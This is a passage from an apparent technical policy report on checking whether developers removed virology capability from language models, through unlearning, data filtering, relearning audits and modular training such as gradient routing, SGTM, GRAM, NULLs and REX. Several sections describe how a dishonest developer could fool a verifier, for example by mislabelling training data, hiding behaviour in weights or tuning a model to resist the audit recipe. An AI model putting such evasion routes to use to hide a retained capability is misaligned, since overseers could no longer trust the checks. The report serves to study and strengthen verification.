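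O'Brien and colleagues attacked a related method, circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles rather than biology texts was enough to make the protection fail quickly, so a user who adapted the model for a harmless purpose could undo it by accident.

Training on unrelated text does not always bring back what a model was made to forget. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a small test model so that it would stop completing a phrase with a secret it had memorised. Training on other text did not bring the secret back, but training on the secret itself did so in one to three steps, depending on which weights had been edited. The unedited model needed two. In *BLADE* (2026), the new method performed far better than a rival on a test that uses invented biographies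 before any attack, but both did worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten data.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation. A model's activations vary mostly along a few main directions and only slightly along many minor ones. RMU changes activations mainly along the main directions, and later training can easily reverse those changes. The paper proposes changing activations only along the minor directions, which may well slow an attacker down but still redirects knowledge rather than removing it.

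### Models that never learned the subject

The alternative is to leave the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They gave each model the same design and 550 billion tokens of training, and varied only the content of the text. To filter the text, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then set aside every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92 percent of the training documents passed. A small classifier could then review the rest and release the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than one percent of the computation used for training.

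Their stronger version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list had caught, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. On the stricter test, which gave no list of choices, the filtered models scored at chance level. They showed no clear loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

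Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a cookery article with one medical sentence would lose only that sentence. In their strictest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. Their largest token-filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

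So "never learned" is a matter of degree, and how much a filtered model still learns depends on the classifier. The token classifier had an error rate of 11 percent, measured against imperfect labels. When Rathi and Radford added artificial errors, even a small increase made the filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this discards more harmless text. Even small amounts of missed text can matter, because models learn from fragments. Radford's earlier work found that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, had learned basic French from phrases quoted in them.

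Filtering also leaves a model's general abilities in place. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a helpful prompt together. A capable model may also be able to work out some missing facts from the biology and chemistry it did learn. Rathi and Radford suspect that much larger models might acquire a dangerous capability from a few examples that slip through the filter, or from examples in the prompt.

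The wording of an agreement matters because a promise that a model never saw virology texts is different from a promise that it cannot help with virology. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", a method should not suppress a capability that a model trained without the data would have anyway. That is a sensible standard for deleting data, but a rival worried about weapons may want that capability suppressed too.

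### The relearning test as an audit

The contrast between RMU and filtered models suggests how a verifier could test a claim of removal. It chooses texts on the subject and a target score, fine-tunes a copy of the developer's model, and records how many tokens of text the model needs to reach the target. It does the same with a reference model that never learned the subject. The result is a ratio:

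relearning ratio = (tokens the audited model needs) / (tokens the reference model needs)

If the developer removed the capability, the ratio should be near one. A ratio far below one means the weights still held something useful and the developer had only suppressed the capability.

The ratio depends heavily on the reference model. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, using the learning rate that worked fastest for that model. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained without medical tokens, a ratio of about 0.08. It needed two-thirds as many as the document-filtered model, a ratio of about 0.67. An auditor with only the second comparison might conclude that RMU had removed most of the knowledge, but that ratio is higher because more medical content had leaked into the document-filtered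 model.

The fine-tuning itself is cheap. One of the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. The model in the example has about 72 times as many weights. If the computation grows in proportion, an equivalent run would take about 2,500 GPU-hours and cost $5,000 at the two dollars an hour assumed earlier. Twenty runs with different texts and settings would cost $100,000, about 0.2 percent of the assumed cost of training. Collecting good text is a separate expense, which O'Brien and colleagues think could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. A verifier would need similar amounts of both.

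The reference is far more expensive. A proper one has the same design, size and training as the audited model, but without the virology, and training it brings r, the verifier's spending as a share of the training cost, back to about one. If the developer pays for the reference instead, r stays low, but the developer has a filtered model that it could use in place of the edited one. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, make the same point about deleting individual records. They suggest retraining only a few times, to check that the test works, and then using the test on cheaper deletion methods.

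A smaller reference model would save most of the money, but the auditor would have to extrapolate to the larger model. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up, so a figure from a model with seven billion weights does not apply directly to one with 500 billion.

Gulati and Wunder also show how an auditor can be misled without a retrained model as a reference. They fine-tuned small models on 1,000 text records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. A common test measures how well a score based on the model's loss separates the deleted records from others the model never saw. Many researchers read a result of 0.5, which means the score cannot separate them, as successful deletion. In one case the model retrained without the 200 records got 0.257. The test would have rejected a perfect deletion, apparently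 because the comparison records were a different sort of text. With better-matched records the result was 0.523. These experiments only covered records added in fine-tuning, and a body of knowledge learned over a whole training run would be harder to audit.

One reference may not be enough either, because two training runs on the same data give somewhat different models. The audit in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026), which deals with financial models, uses several models trained with the disputed data and several without, each from a different random start:

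d′ = (average loss without the data − average loss with it) / (typical spread between runs)

If d′ is large, the auditor can see which of the two groups a suspect model resembles. If d′ is near zero, the test cannot tell the groups apart, and the auditor learns nothing from a pass. Several training runs of each kind would be too expensive for a model that costs $48 million to train.

The test also requires someone to fine-tune a copy of the weights, which the developer will not want to give to a rival. If fine-tuning restores the model's virology capability, it creates the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent, and someone then has to destroy it.

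### Why failure to recover a capability is weak evidence

If the verifier does all this and the capability does not come back, it has learned that a certain amount of training, on certain texts and with certain settings, was not enough to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues describe their attacks as giving only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and expect that different attacks would extract more. They also point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

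Studies vary widely in how much effort they put into recovering the capability. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which deals with toxic language, follows an established protocol that trains the model on ten examples of the unwanted text or 1,000 examples of other text. A model that passes this test might still fail after a few hours of more intensive training.

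*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes this as a one-sided test. In experiments with image classifiers, most unlearned models fell outside the range of variation among properly retrained ones, although their accuracy on the forgotten images was close to zero. A result outside the range shows that something is wrong, but a result inside it shows only that the measurement found no trace.

Passing the test also becomes less informative once developers know how it works. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), also on image classifiers, scores how slowly a model relearns by adding up its errors over 100 epochs on the forgotten data, then trains the model for a high score. This makes sense for a defender who wants to delay attackers, but a developer who wanted to keep a capability could use the same idea to make the weights resist the inspector's usual relearning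 recipe while keeping a different recipe that works. The verifier could vary its methods without warning, though this would take more work.

The test can also err in the other direction. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology texts that a language model had filled with deliberate errors, and the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up. They suspect that the texts helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. An auditor who saw only the higher scores could accuse an honest developer.

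### Whether an ordinary model has a part to remove

If a finished model kept virology in a small group of neurons, a verifier could ask the developer to delete them and repeat the test. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for such groups in three open-weight models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, which have 939,008 of the relevant neurons between them. They recorded how active each neuron was, on average, for four subject areas: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They then worked out each neuron's share:

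share for biomedicine = activity on biomedical text / total activity over all four areas

A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each subject. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 0.60 for any subject. When the researchers repeated the exercise with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of the neurons had a share above 0.60.

They also switched off the two percent of neurons most selective for each area and compared the damage with the effect of switching off the same number at random. In the largest model, switching off the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 and on English text by 0.013. The damage was much less specific for the subjects. Accuracy fell by 0.12 to 0.18 on average in the subject whose neurons they switched off, and by 0.03 to 0.08 in the others. The subject neurons were therefore somewhat specialized,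 but switching them off did not remove a subject cleanly.

Yet a simple probe could identify a question's subject from the activations with more than 85 percent accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap to the training text. Chinese and English use almost entirely different tokens, so training on each changes different neurons. Biology and physics papers share their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so training on either adjusts largely the same weights.

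Detecting a subject with a probe is poor evidence that a model knows the subject. Rathi and Radford found that a probe could separate medical from other text almost as well in models trained on filtered data as in models trained on unfiltered data. An inspector whose probe detects virology in a model's activations may have found only that the model can recognise the topic.

Even the separable parts affected more than their labels suggest. Switching off the code neurons lowered the models' scores by 16 to 24 percentage points on a test of school mathematics written in English. The study is limited because the models are small, the four subjects are broad, and the paper is an early draft with placeholder entries in its reference list. The researchers also acknowledge that their method could miss some relevant neurons and that narrower subjects might show more structure. Virology is narrower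 than any subject they tried, but it shares even more of its language with the rest of biology, so their explanation gives no reason to expect a separate virology part. A developer who wants one probably has to create it during training, as localisation methods try to do.

### How much a verifier can conclude from finished weights

With only the finished file, the rival can refute a claim of removal more easily than it can confirm one. If virology knowledge returns after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the developer did not remove it, and the test cost the rival a few thousand dollars. The test would catch a developer that applied RMU and sincerely believed the knowledge was gone, a mistake that is likely on the evidence so far.

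If virology does not return, the conclusion depends on how well the reference matches the model, how hard the rival tried to restore the capability, and whether the developer was trying to deceive the rival. If the developer is honest, a relearning ratio near one over many different attempts is good evidence that the capability is absent. No amount of testing is conclusive if the developer is dishonest, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a developer can hide a behaviour in a model's weights so well that no efficient inspection can find it.

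The rival therefore needs evidence about how the model came to lack virology. The developer could have confined virology during training to a part of the model that it later deleted, or it could have records of what the training data contained.

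## Modules trained to hold one capability and then be deleted

Ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject over nearly all of a model's weights, so a developer who wants virology knowledge in one module has to change how the model learns. Researchers call this localisation. They pick some parameters in advance and train the model so that one capability collects there. Several groups have tried it on small language models since 2024.

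Their models are the closest anyone has come to the one in the example, where virology sits in 20 gigabytes that the developer can overwrite with zeros. The rival can check the zeros in minutes by comparing files. It is much harder to show that the other 98 percent of the weights did not also learn virology.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. In the forward pass of a training step, the model makes a prediction from the text. In the backward pass, the computer works back from the loss, layer by layer, to find how changing each weight would affect the loss. Gradient routing doesn't change the forward pass, but it multiplies parts of the backward pass by numbers that the developer chooses for each piece of text. A one lets the learning signal through and a zero blocks it, so the developer can steer what the model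 learns from virology text towards a few chosen neurons.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a small network to compress each picture into 32 numbers and redraw it from those numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. To check the split, they trained a separate network, which they called a certificate, to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A verifier of a language model would want a similar result, in which an independent attempt to recover the removed capability from what remains clearly fails.

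The next test tried to make a language model of 28 million weights forget children's stories that mention forests or trees, which were a fifth of its training stories. Cloud and colleagues added neurons to some layers, routed the learning from the forest stories to them, deleted them, and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning on the other stories. When every forest story was labeled, a model trained on filtered text was the hardest to retrain. When some labels were missing, the routed model forgot more than the filtered one. It also became worse at the other stories, especially when more text was routed.

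They then tested virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens, among them "COVID", "RNA", "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology texts that go with the WMDP test and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. After 32 steps of repair training on web text and an attack of 20 training steps on two of the biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The effect on virology was real but small, since a rise of 0.18 means that the model typically gives the right next token about a sixth less probability than before.

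The repair also costs the rival its cheapest check, because after fine-tuning the files no longer match outside the module.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the training so that the model needs no repair. Their method is called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each layer they mark one of the 32 attention heads, which are the units that let one word affect how the model processes another, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. This is about 3 percent of the heads and 1.6 percent of the neurons, close to the module's share in the example. Supposing that the subject to remove is biology, the training program treats text in one of three ways:

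| Training text | What makes the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole model | Only the marked part |
| Labelled as something else | The model with the marked part set to zero | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | All |

At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the marked part to zero. The rest of the model can work without it because the model always trained without that part on text labelled as something else.

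The older method blocked the learning signal at the neurons' outputs. This also weakened the signal to earlier layers, and the text it was meant to keep out could still change some of the weights in the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues compute the whole gradient as usual and set the unwanted entries to zero just before the update, which works much better. When they ran the older method on Wikipedia articles, the finished model was only about as good as a model trained on filtered text was 20 percent of the way through its training.

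To see what the masking does, suppose a model predicts a + m, where a is an ordinary weight and m a marked one, and the right answer for a biology passage is 1. If a = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the prediction is 0.4, the squared error is 0.36, and the error's slope is −1.2 for both weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training would raise both weights by 0.12, but SGTM raises only m, to 0.22. After enough biology passages, m reaches 0.7 and the prediction is right. When the developer then sets m to zero, the prediction drops to 0.3, which is what a alone gave before any training on biology.

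### Absorption

This approach would be of limited use if it worked only on labelled text, because a model also learns from passages a classifier misses.

Cloud and colleagues found that routed models partly escape this. In one experiment they took a model of 303 million weights and routed the learning from a single word, "California", to one of the numbers that pass between its layers. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Texas, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. They call the effect absorption and explain it in three steps:

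1. The labelled text creates features in the marked part that are useful for the whole subject.
2. Those features take part in the model's predictions on unlabelled text about the same subject, which lowers the error there.
3. With little error left, the rest of the model has little to learn from that text.

In the earlier two-weight example, suppose m has already reached 0.7 when an unlabelled biology passage arrives. The prediction is 1, the slopes are zero, and neither weight changes. If the developer had filtered out the labelled passages instead, the model would have no trained m. Its prediction would be 0.3, the slope would be −1.4, and a would rise to 0.44. Real passages differ from one another, so m reduces the error without eliminating it, and some of the learning still goes into a.

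Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They measured how strongly each test story would change each group of weights if nothing were masked. As absorption predicts, Spanish stories mostly affected the marked weights and English stories mostly affected the rest. But the unmarked weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish those weights had learned. They suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Absorption therefore seems to be real, but the explanation is incomplete, and a verifier should treat it as a regularity seen in small models.

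### How much leaks into the remaining weights

Leakage is the knowledge of the target subject that ends up in the weights the developer keeps. Shilov and colleagues measured it by comparison. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus a known quantity of Spanish, which gave them a curve of how well a model predicts Spanish after a given number of Spanish tokens. They then placed each SGTM model on the curve:

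leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.007. A filtered model has a leakage of one by definition, because it learns from missed text in the ordinary way. For the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

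These numbers are good, but Spanish is probably an easy case, since Armstrong and colleagues found that even ordinary models keep languages more separate than subjects. Leakage is also reported as a fraction, while a rival would care about the total amount leaked. If a developer's classifier missed 100 million tokens of virology and one percent leaked, the remaining weights would hold as much virology as an ordinary model learns from a million tokens, or several textbooks.

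### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In the most relevant SGTM experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. Their labels came from Wikipedia's classifier, which sorts whole articles by topic, so an article on a drug could contain a lot of biology and still be labelled medicine. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. The researchers trained on a random tenth of the other articles as labelled text and on the rest as unlabelled text.

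For comparison they trained two models on filtered text. The light filter dropped the biology articles. The strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, the share of the training computation that an ordinary model could do without and still match the model in question:

| Model | Biology | Related sciences | Other subjects |
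|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Light filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

After the deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology no better than an ordinary model trained with one percent of the computation. It kept much more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. The filtered models beat the ordinary one on other subjects because they trained on extra general text in place of the dropped articles. SGTM loses 5 percent of the training computation, as shown in the last column (the paper also gives 6 percent). On the $48 million training run assumed earlier, that loss would be $2.4 to $2.9 million.

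A high loss alone proves little, since RMU also produces one, but the SGTM model's errors rose moderately across the biology tokens instead of reaching the extremes that RMU causes. It also held up when Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text, until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model:

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Edited with RMU | 13 million |
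| Light filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM after deletion | 92 million |

The original training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, and the SGTM model had to train on two-thirds as many to relearn the subject. Its relearning ratio, measured against the strictly filtered model, is 1.0, while RMU's is about 0.14. By this test, the deletion appears to have removed the capability.

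A model that is worse in general might also relearn slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. The SGTM model took about as long to relearn as the lightly filtered one. But its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was only shallowly removed. The filtered models are also imperfect references, because they could learn some biology from articles on other topics. A ratio of one therefore means only that removal worked as well as filtering, which is a weaker result than never having learned any biology.

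One clear attraction of SGTM for verification is that it gives the developer a precise rule, under which labelled biology text must not change any weight outside the marked part. An outsider could in principle check the training records to see whether the developer followed it.

Its strictness also made the model poor at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 percent, because only a small part of the network could learn from labelled biology text. A rival who questioned the model before and after deletion would see a weak model become weaker, which is little evidence that the module ever held much. Looser masks cut the penalty before deletion to 30 percent but left more biology behind, with a penalty of 88 percent after deletion. A developer who wants a capable model to use or sell before the deletion would prefer the looser version, but the rival should prefer the stricter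 one.

### Several modules in one model

In July 2026 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They wanted a company to be able to train one model and switch subjects on for some customers and off for others. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons for each subject to every layer, beside a large core that is always on:

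output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + … + m₄ · module₄(x)

Each m is one if the module is on and zero if it is off. Deleting a module removes its term from the sum.

On a virology passage, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the passage, while the core learns from it only with a probability that the developer sets. The core always learns from general text. A randomly chosen module occasionally also takes part, so that the core works about equally well whichever modules are on.

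Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, with an ordinary model trained on all the text as the baseline:

compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needs to reach the same loss) / (all the baseline's training steps)

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 60 percent of the way through its training.

The first experiment used children's stories on 48 topics, with modules for four of them. Given a story about a strange whirring noise, the model continued it with a small glowing alien when the module for alien stories was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted. Averaged over the removed topics, the ratio was 0.77 after deletion and 0.78 for models trained on filtered text. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.86 and 0.87. For MaxEnt, a method that edits a finished model to be uncertain about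 a subject, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost full recovery. The ratios are high even for filtered models, presumably because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires predicting simple English.

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 percent of the total, a much smaller share than biology had in the Wikipedia experiment. One GRAM model came close to the results of five separately trained filtered models and resisted fine-tuning about as well, using about as much compute as a single training run. Fine-tuning again restored most of what MaxEnt had suppressed.

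GRAM also worked when some labels were missing. In a model of 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the text and let the core and every module learn from that half. After they deleted the modules, the average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for a filtered model that had kept all the unlabelled text. The GRAM model did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. They had to make the modules much smaller than before to get this result. They attribute the advantage to absorption but have not tested this directly.

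### Whether GRAM's results hold up for larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training text in proportion. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind their baselines and recovered less with fine-tuning. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

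The recovery test is mild. The attacker gets about half a million tokens of text on each removed subject, whatever the size of the model. That is 1.3 percent of the subject's training text for a model with 800 million weights and about 0.2 percent for one with 5 billion. Some of the improvement with size therefore comes from the attack shrinking relative to the training text. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much text on their filtered models, and Roland and colleagues say that a bigger budget should bring back some of the capability even in a filtered model.

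The other difficulty is that the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and a larger baseline is much better at everything. In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues note that bigger models are still better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms. A developer can use the ratio to check whether deletion works as well as filtering, but a rival worried about weapons needs to know what the remaining model can do. A very large model without its virology module may be more useful to a weapon-maker than a small model that has one. The experiments do not settle how likely that is.

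GRAM also gives less assurance than SGTM about how a model was trained. In the 800-million-weight model, the core learned from half of the labelled virology batches by design. Roland and colleagues tested the full range of this setting on the children's stories. When the core never learned from labelled text on the chosen topics, the ratio on removed topics was 0.69. When it always did, the ratio was 0.89, rising to 0.97 after fine-tuning, so the deletion achieved very little. Raising the setting also improved general performance from 0.90 to 0.97, which gives developers a reason to raise it. A verifier cannot tell from the layout of the finished file which setting the developer used.

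A simpler design, which Roland and colleagues included as a comparison, may be better for a verifier. They trained a core on filtered text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, for each subject. With complete labels, this did about as well as GRAM. Because the core is finished before any virology training begins, the developer could publish a commitment to it at that point, and removing the add-on would restore exactly the committed file. The verifier would still have to check whether the filter had worked, but not whether virology had entered the core during later training. However, the core has no protection against text the filter misses. With half the labels missing, the adapters scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, no better than filtering.

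The deleted part is small in all of these designs. At two bytes per weight, the virology module of the 800-million-weight GRAM model would take up less than 100 megabytes, and anyone who kept a copy could put it back and restore the whole capability.

### A separate set of neurons for each source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, June 2026) introduces NULLs, models designed to forget a single document or publisher, for example after a copyright claim, without harming what they learned from other sources.

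Each layer of a NULL has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Each source switches on 100 sinks, which a random-number generator seeded with the source's name picks, so the same source always gets the same sinks. Nothing blocks the gradient, so the shared neurons and the source's sinks all learn from its text.

Interference separates the knowledge. The shared neurons change with every document, so updates from other documents keep overwriting a fact that appears in only one. Each sink is active for only 1.25 percent of the sources, so less is overwritten there and the sinks learn the fact sooner. Once the sinks predict it, little error remains to train the shared neurons, and any trace of the fact in them fades. Facts that many documents repeat build up in the shared neurons.

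Ghosal and colleagues trained a model of one billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. They tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions and scored the answers with a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (probability of the right answer) / (average probability of plausible wrong answers)

A fact counted as known if the ratio was above one. To make the model forget an article, the researchers switched on the sinks of the most similar article instead of the target article's own sinks. The ratio then fell to nearly zero for most facts that appeared only in the target article, and barely changed for facts that also appeared in other articles. A model trained without the target articles gave similar results. Some facts from a single article survived in both models, apparently because the models could infer them from other knowledge. Two standard methods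 of unlearning after training damaged the shared facts about as fast as the targeted ones.

A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among about 5,000 clusters of web text. With the books' sinks off, the model relearned the books at about the same pace as a model that had never trained on them, and it was about as hard to extract passages from with specially constructed prompts. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books after training returned to the level it had before unlearning within ten steps of fine-tuning.

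This is an impressive way to forget documents, and retraining is the right comparison. It has serious problems as a way to show a rival that a model's virology capability is gone, because switching the sinks off changes no weights. Anyone with the model file, the generator and the name of the source can work out which sinks to switch back on. This report therefore classes the method as suppression, although it looks like removal in the paper's attacks, which left the sinks off.

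Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer could set a source's sinks to zero permanently, but their experiments only switched sinks on and off. Permanent deletion would also damage unrelated knowledge if a subject spans many sources, because each sink serves about 75,000 Wikipedia articles. Zeroing the sinks of one article would do little harm, but zeroing those of 100 virology articles would delete about 72 percent of all sinks (1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰) and much of what the model knew about other subjects. To avoid this, the developer would have to define all of virology as a single source before training.

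Even then, a NULL is designed to keep whatever several sources have in common. Much of virology also appears in texts on medicine, genetics and public health, so the shared neurons would keep it. This suits a copyright claim, where the law protects one publisher's text, but not an agreement about what a model can do.

### What the verifier still has to take on trust

The most serious gap is in the labels, which a developer could falsify. Absorption works only if the marked part is on while the model processes a passage. SGTM sets the marked part to zero for text labelled as something else, so the rest of the model has to learn whatever that text contains. GRAM turns every module off for most general batches. If a developer put virology papers in the general text, it would teach virology to the weights it planned to keep. It could then correctly delete the module in front of the rival, and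 the model would still have the capability.

None of the experiments tested this kind of cheating. In the Spanish tests by Shilov and colleagues, the text labelled as English was English. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random and list non-random label errors as an open question. Honest errors may well follow a pattern too, since a classifier is likely to miss some kinds of text more often than others. To rule out false labels, a verifier needs evidence about the training data, which the finished file cannot provide.

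The verifier also cannot measure leakage cheaply in the full-size model. The method of Shilov and colleagues requires a series of ordinary models, each trained on a known amount of data on the subject. At full size, each would cost about as much as the original training run, so r, the verifier's spending as a share of the training cost, would be well above one. The only affordable option is to measure leakage in small models and extrapolate.

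Applying these results to the example would require a long extrapolation. The largest model in any of these experiments had 5 billion weights, a hundredth as many as in the example, and SGTM was tested only up to 254 million. The trends up to that size favour localisation. But Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, and their models had a simpler design than the now-common mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network to process each token. According to Roland and colleagues, Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied it to its production models.

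Most of the evidence also rests on loss, while a rival is worried about whether the model can still help with dangerous tasks. Shilov and colleagues write that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. Loss usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but a model that predicts virology papers badly might still give useful help with one dangerous step. Users can also supply missing facts in the prompt. This worked on models trained on filtered data, and Shilov and colleagues expect it to work on models with deleted modules too.

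All these results come from models tested straight after their main training run. Developers normally fine-tune a model to follow instructions before releasing it, and neither Roland and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues know whether the separation would survive that. If the developer deletes the module and then fine-tunes, the remaining weights change, so comparing the files can no longer verify the deletion. If it fine-tunes first, the files will match outside the module, but the fine-tuning may have carried some virology knowledge into the remaining weights.

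## Components kept back when the rest of the model is released

Fine-tuning a model before deleting its module keeps the files comparable, but may carry some of the module's knowledge into the remaining weights. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned first and measured how much knowledge remained after the deletion. They started from already trained open-weight models instead of training their own. Two of these have 35 and 26 billion weights, while the largest model in the localisation experiments had 5 billion.

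In this method, the developer publishes the model without the module but keeps the module for approved users, for example in research and defence. This is withholding, which differs from deletion only in what happens to the module afterwards. The public gets the same file either way, and nobody can tell from that file whether the developer still has the module. (The INF Treaty similarly let owners keep their warheads.) Withholding may be enough for an agreement that aims to keep dangerous knowledge from the public. But the rival in the example wants the developer itself to lose the capability, so it matters to the rival who keeps the module.

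Developers already withhold components of released models for commercial or safety reasons. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the web page for a text-to-speech model, offers the weights and 20 preset voices, but the public weights lack the encoder, which turns a recording of someone's voice into input for the model. According to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from a project that makes software for running models, trying to clone a voice therefore produces an error message, which makes the missing part easy to notice. The removal of a virology module is harder to verify, because a language model without it still answers questions about viruses, only worse.

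### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models already contain parts that a developer can add or take out. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many small groups of neurons, called experts, in place of one large group. A router, which is a small table of weights with one row for each expert, scores all the experts for every token. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs:

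output = g₁ · expert₁(x) + g₂ · expert₂(x) + …

The g's are shares that add up to one, and an expert with a higher score gets a larger share. If a layer runs two experts per token and the top two have scores of 2 and 1, the usual formula gives them shares of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27.

Developers use the mixture-of-experts design to save computation. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models that Jin and colleagues treated, has 40 layers with 256 experts each. For each token, each layer runs eight of these experts plus a shared one. A developer can easily remove an expert by deleting its weights and its row in the router, but ordinary training mixes dangerous knowledge with everything else across many experts.

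### How REX fills the removable experts

The method of Jin and colleagues is called REX, for "Relocating into Removable EXperts". SGTM and GRAM, which build the separation in during the original training, do not work on a finished model, while REX tries to separate knowledge that the model has already mixed. For biology in Qwen3.5, the procedure goes like this:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous biology text and on general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, along with their router rows. Multiply the weights of the eight originals by 0.5 to weaken them.
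2. Train on 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million tokens of general text. Hazardous text may change only the added experts and the router, and general text only the original experts and the router. The added experts cannot run on general text. All other weights, including the attention heads and the shared experts, stay frozen.
3. During this training, add penalties that push biology tokens towards the added experts and other tokens away from them.
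4. Take out the added experts and their router rows, and store them.
5. Clean up the remaining model with a light dose of RMU, the method that scrambles activations on chosen text.
6. Put the stored experts back, fine-tune the complete model on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, and take the experts out again. The result is the public model.

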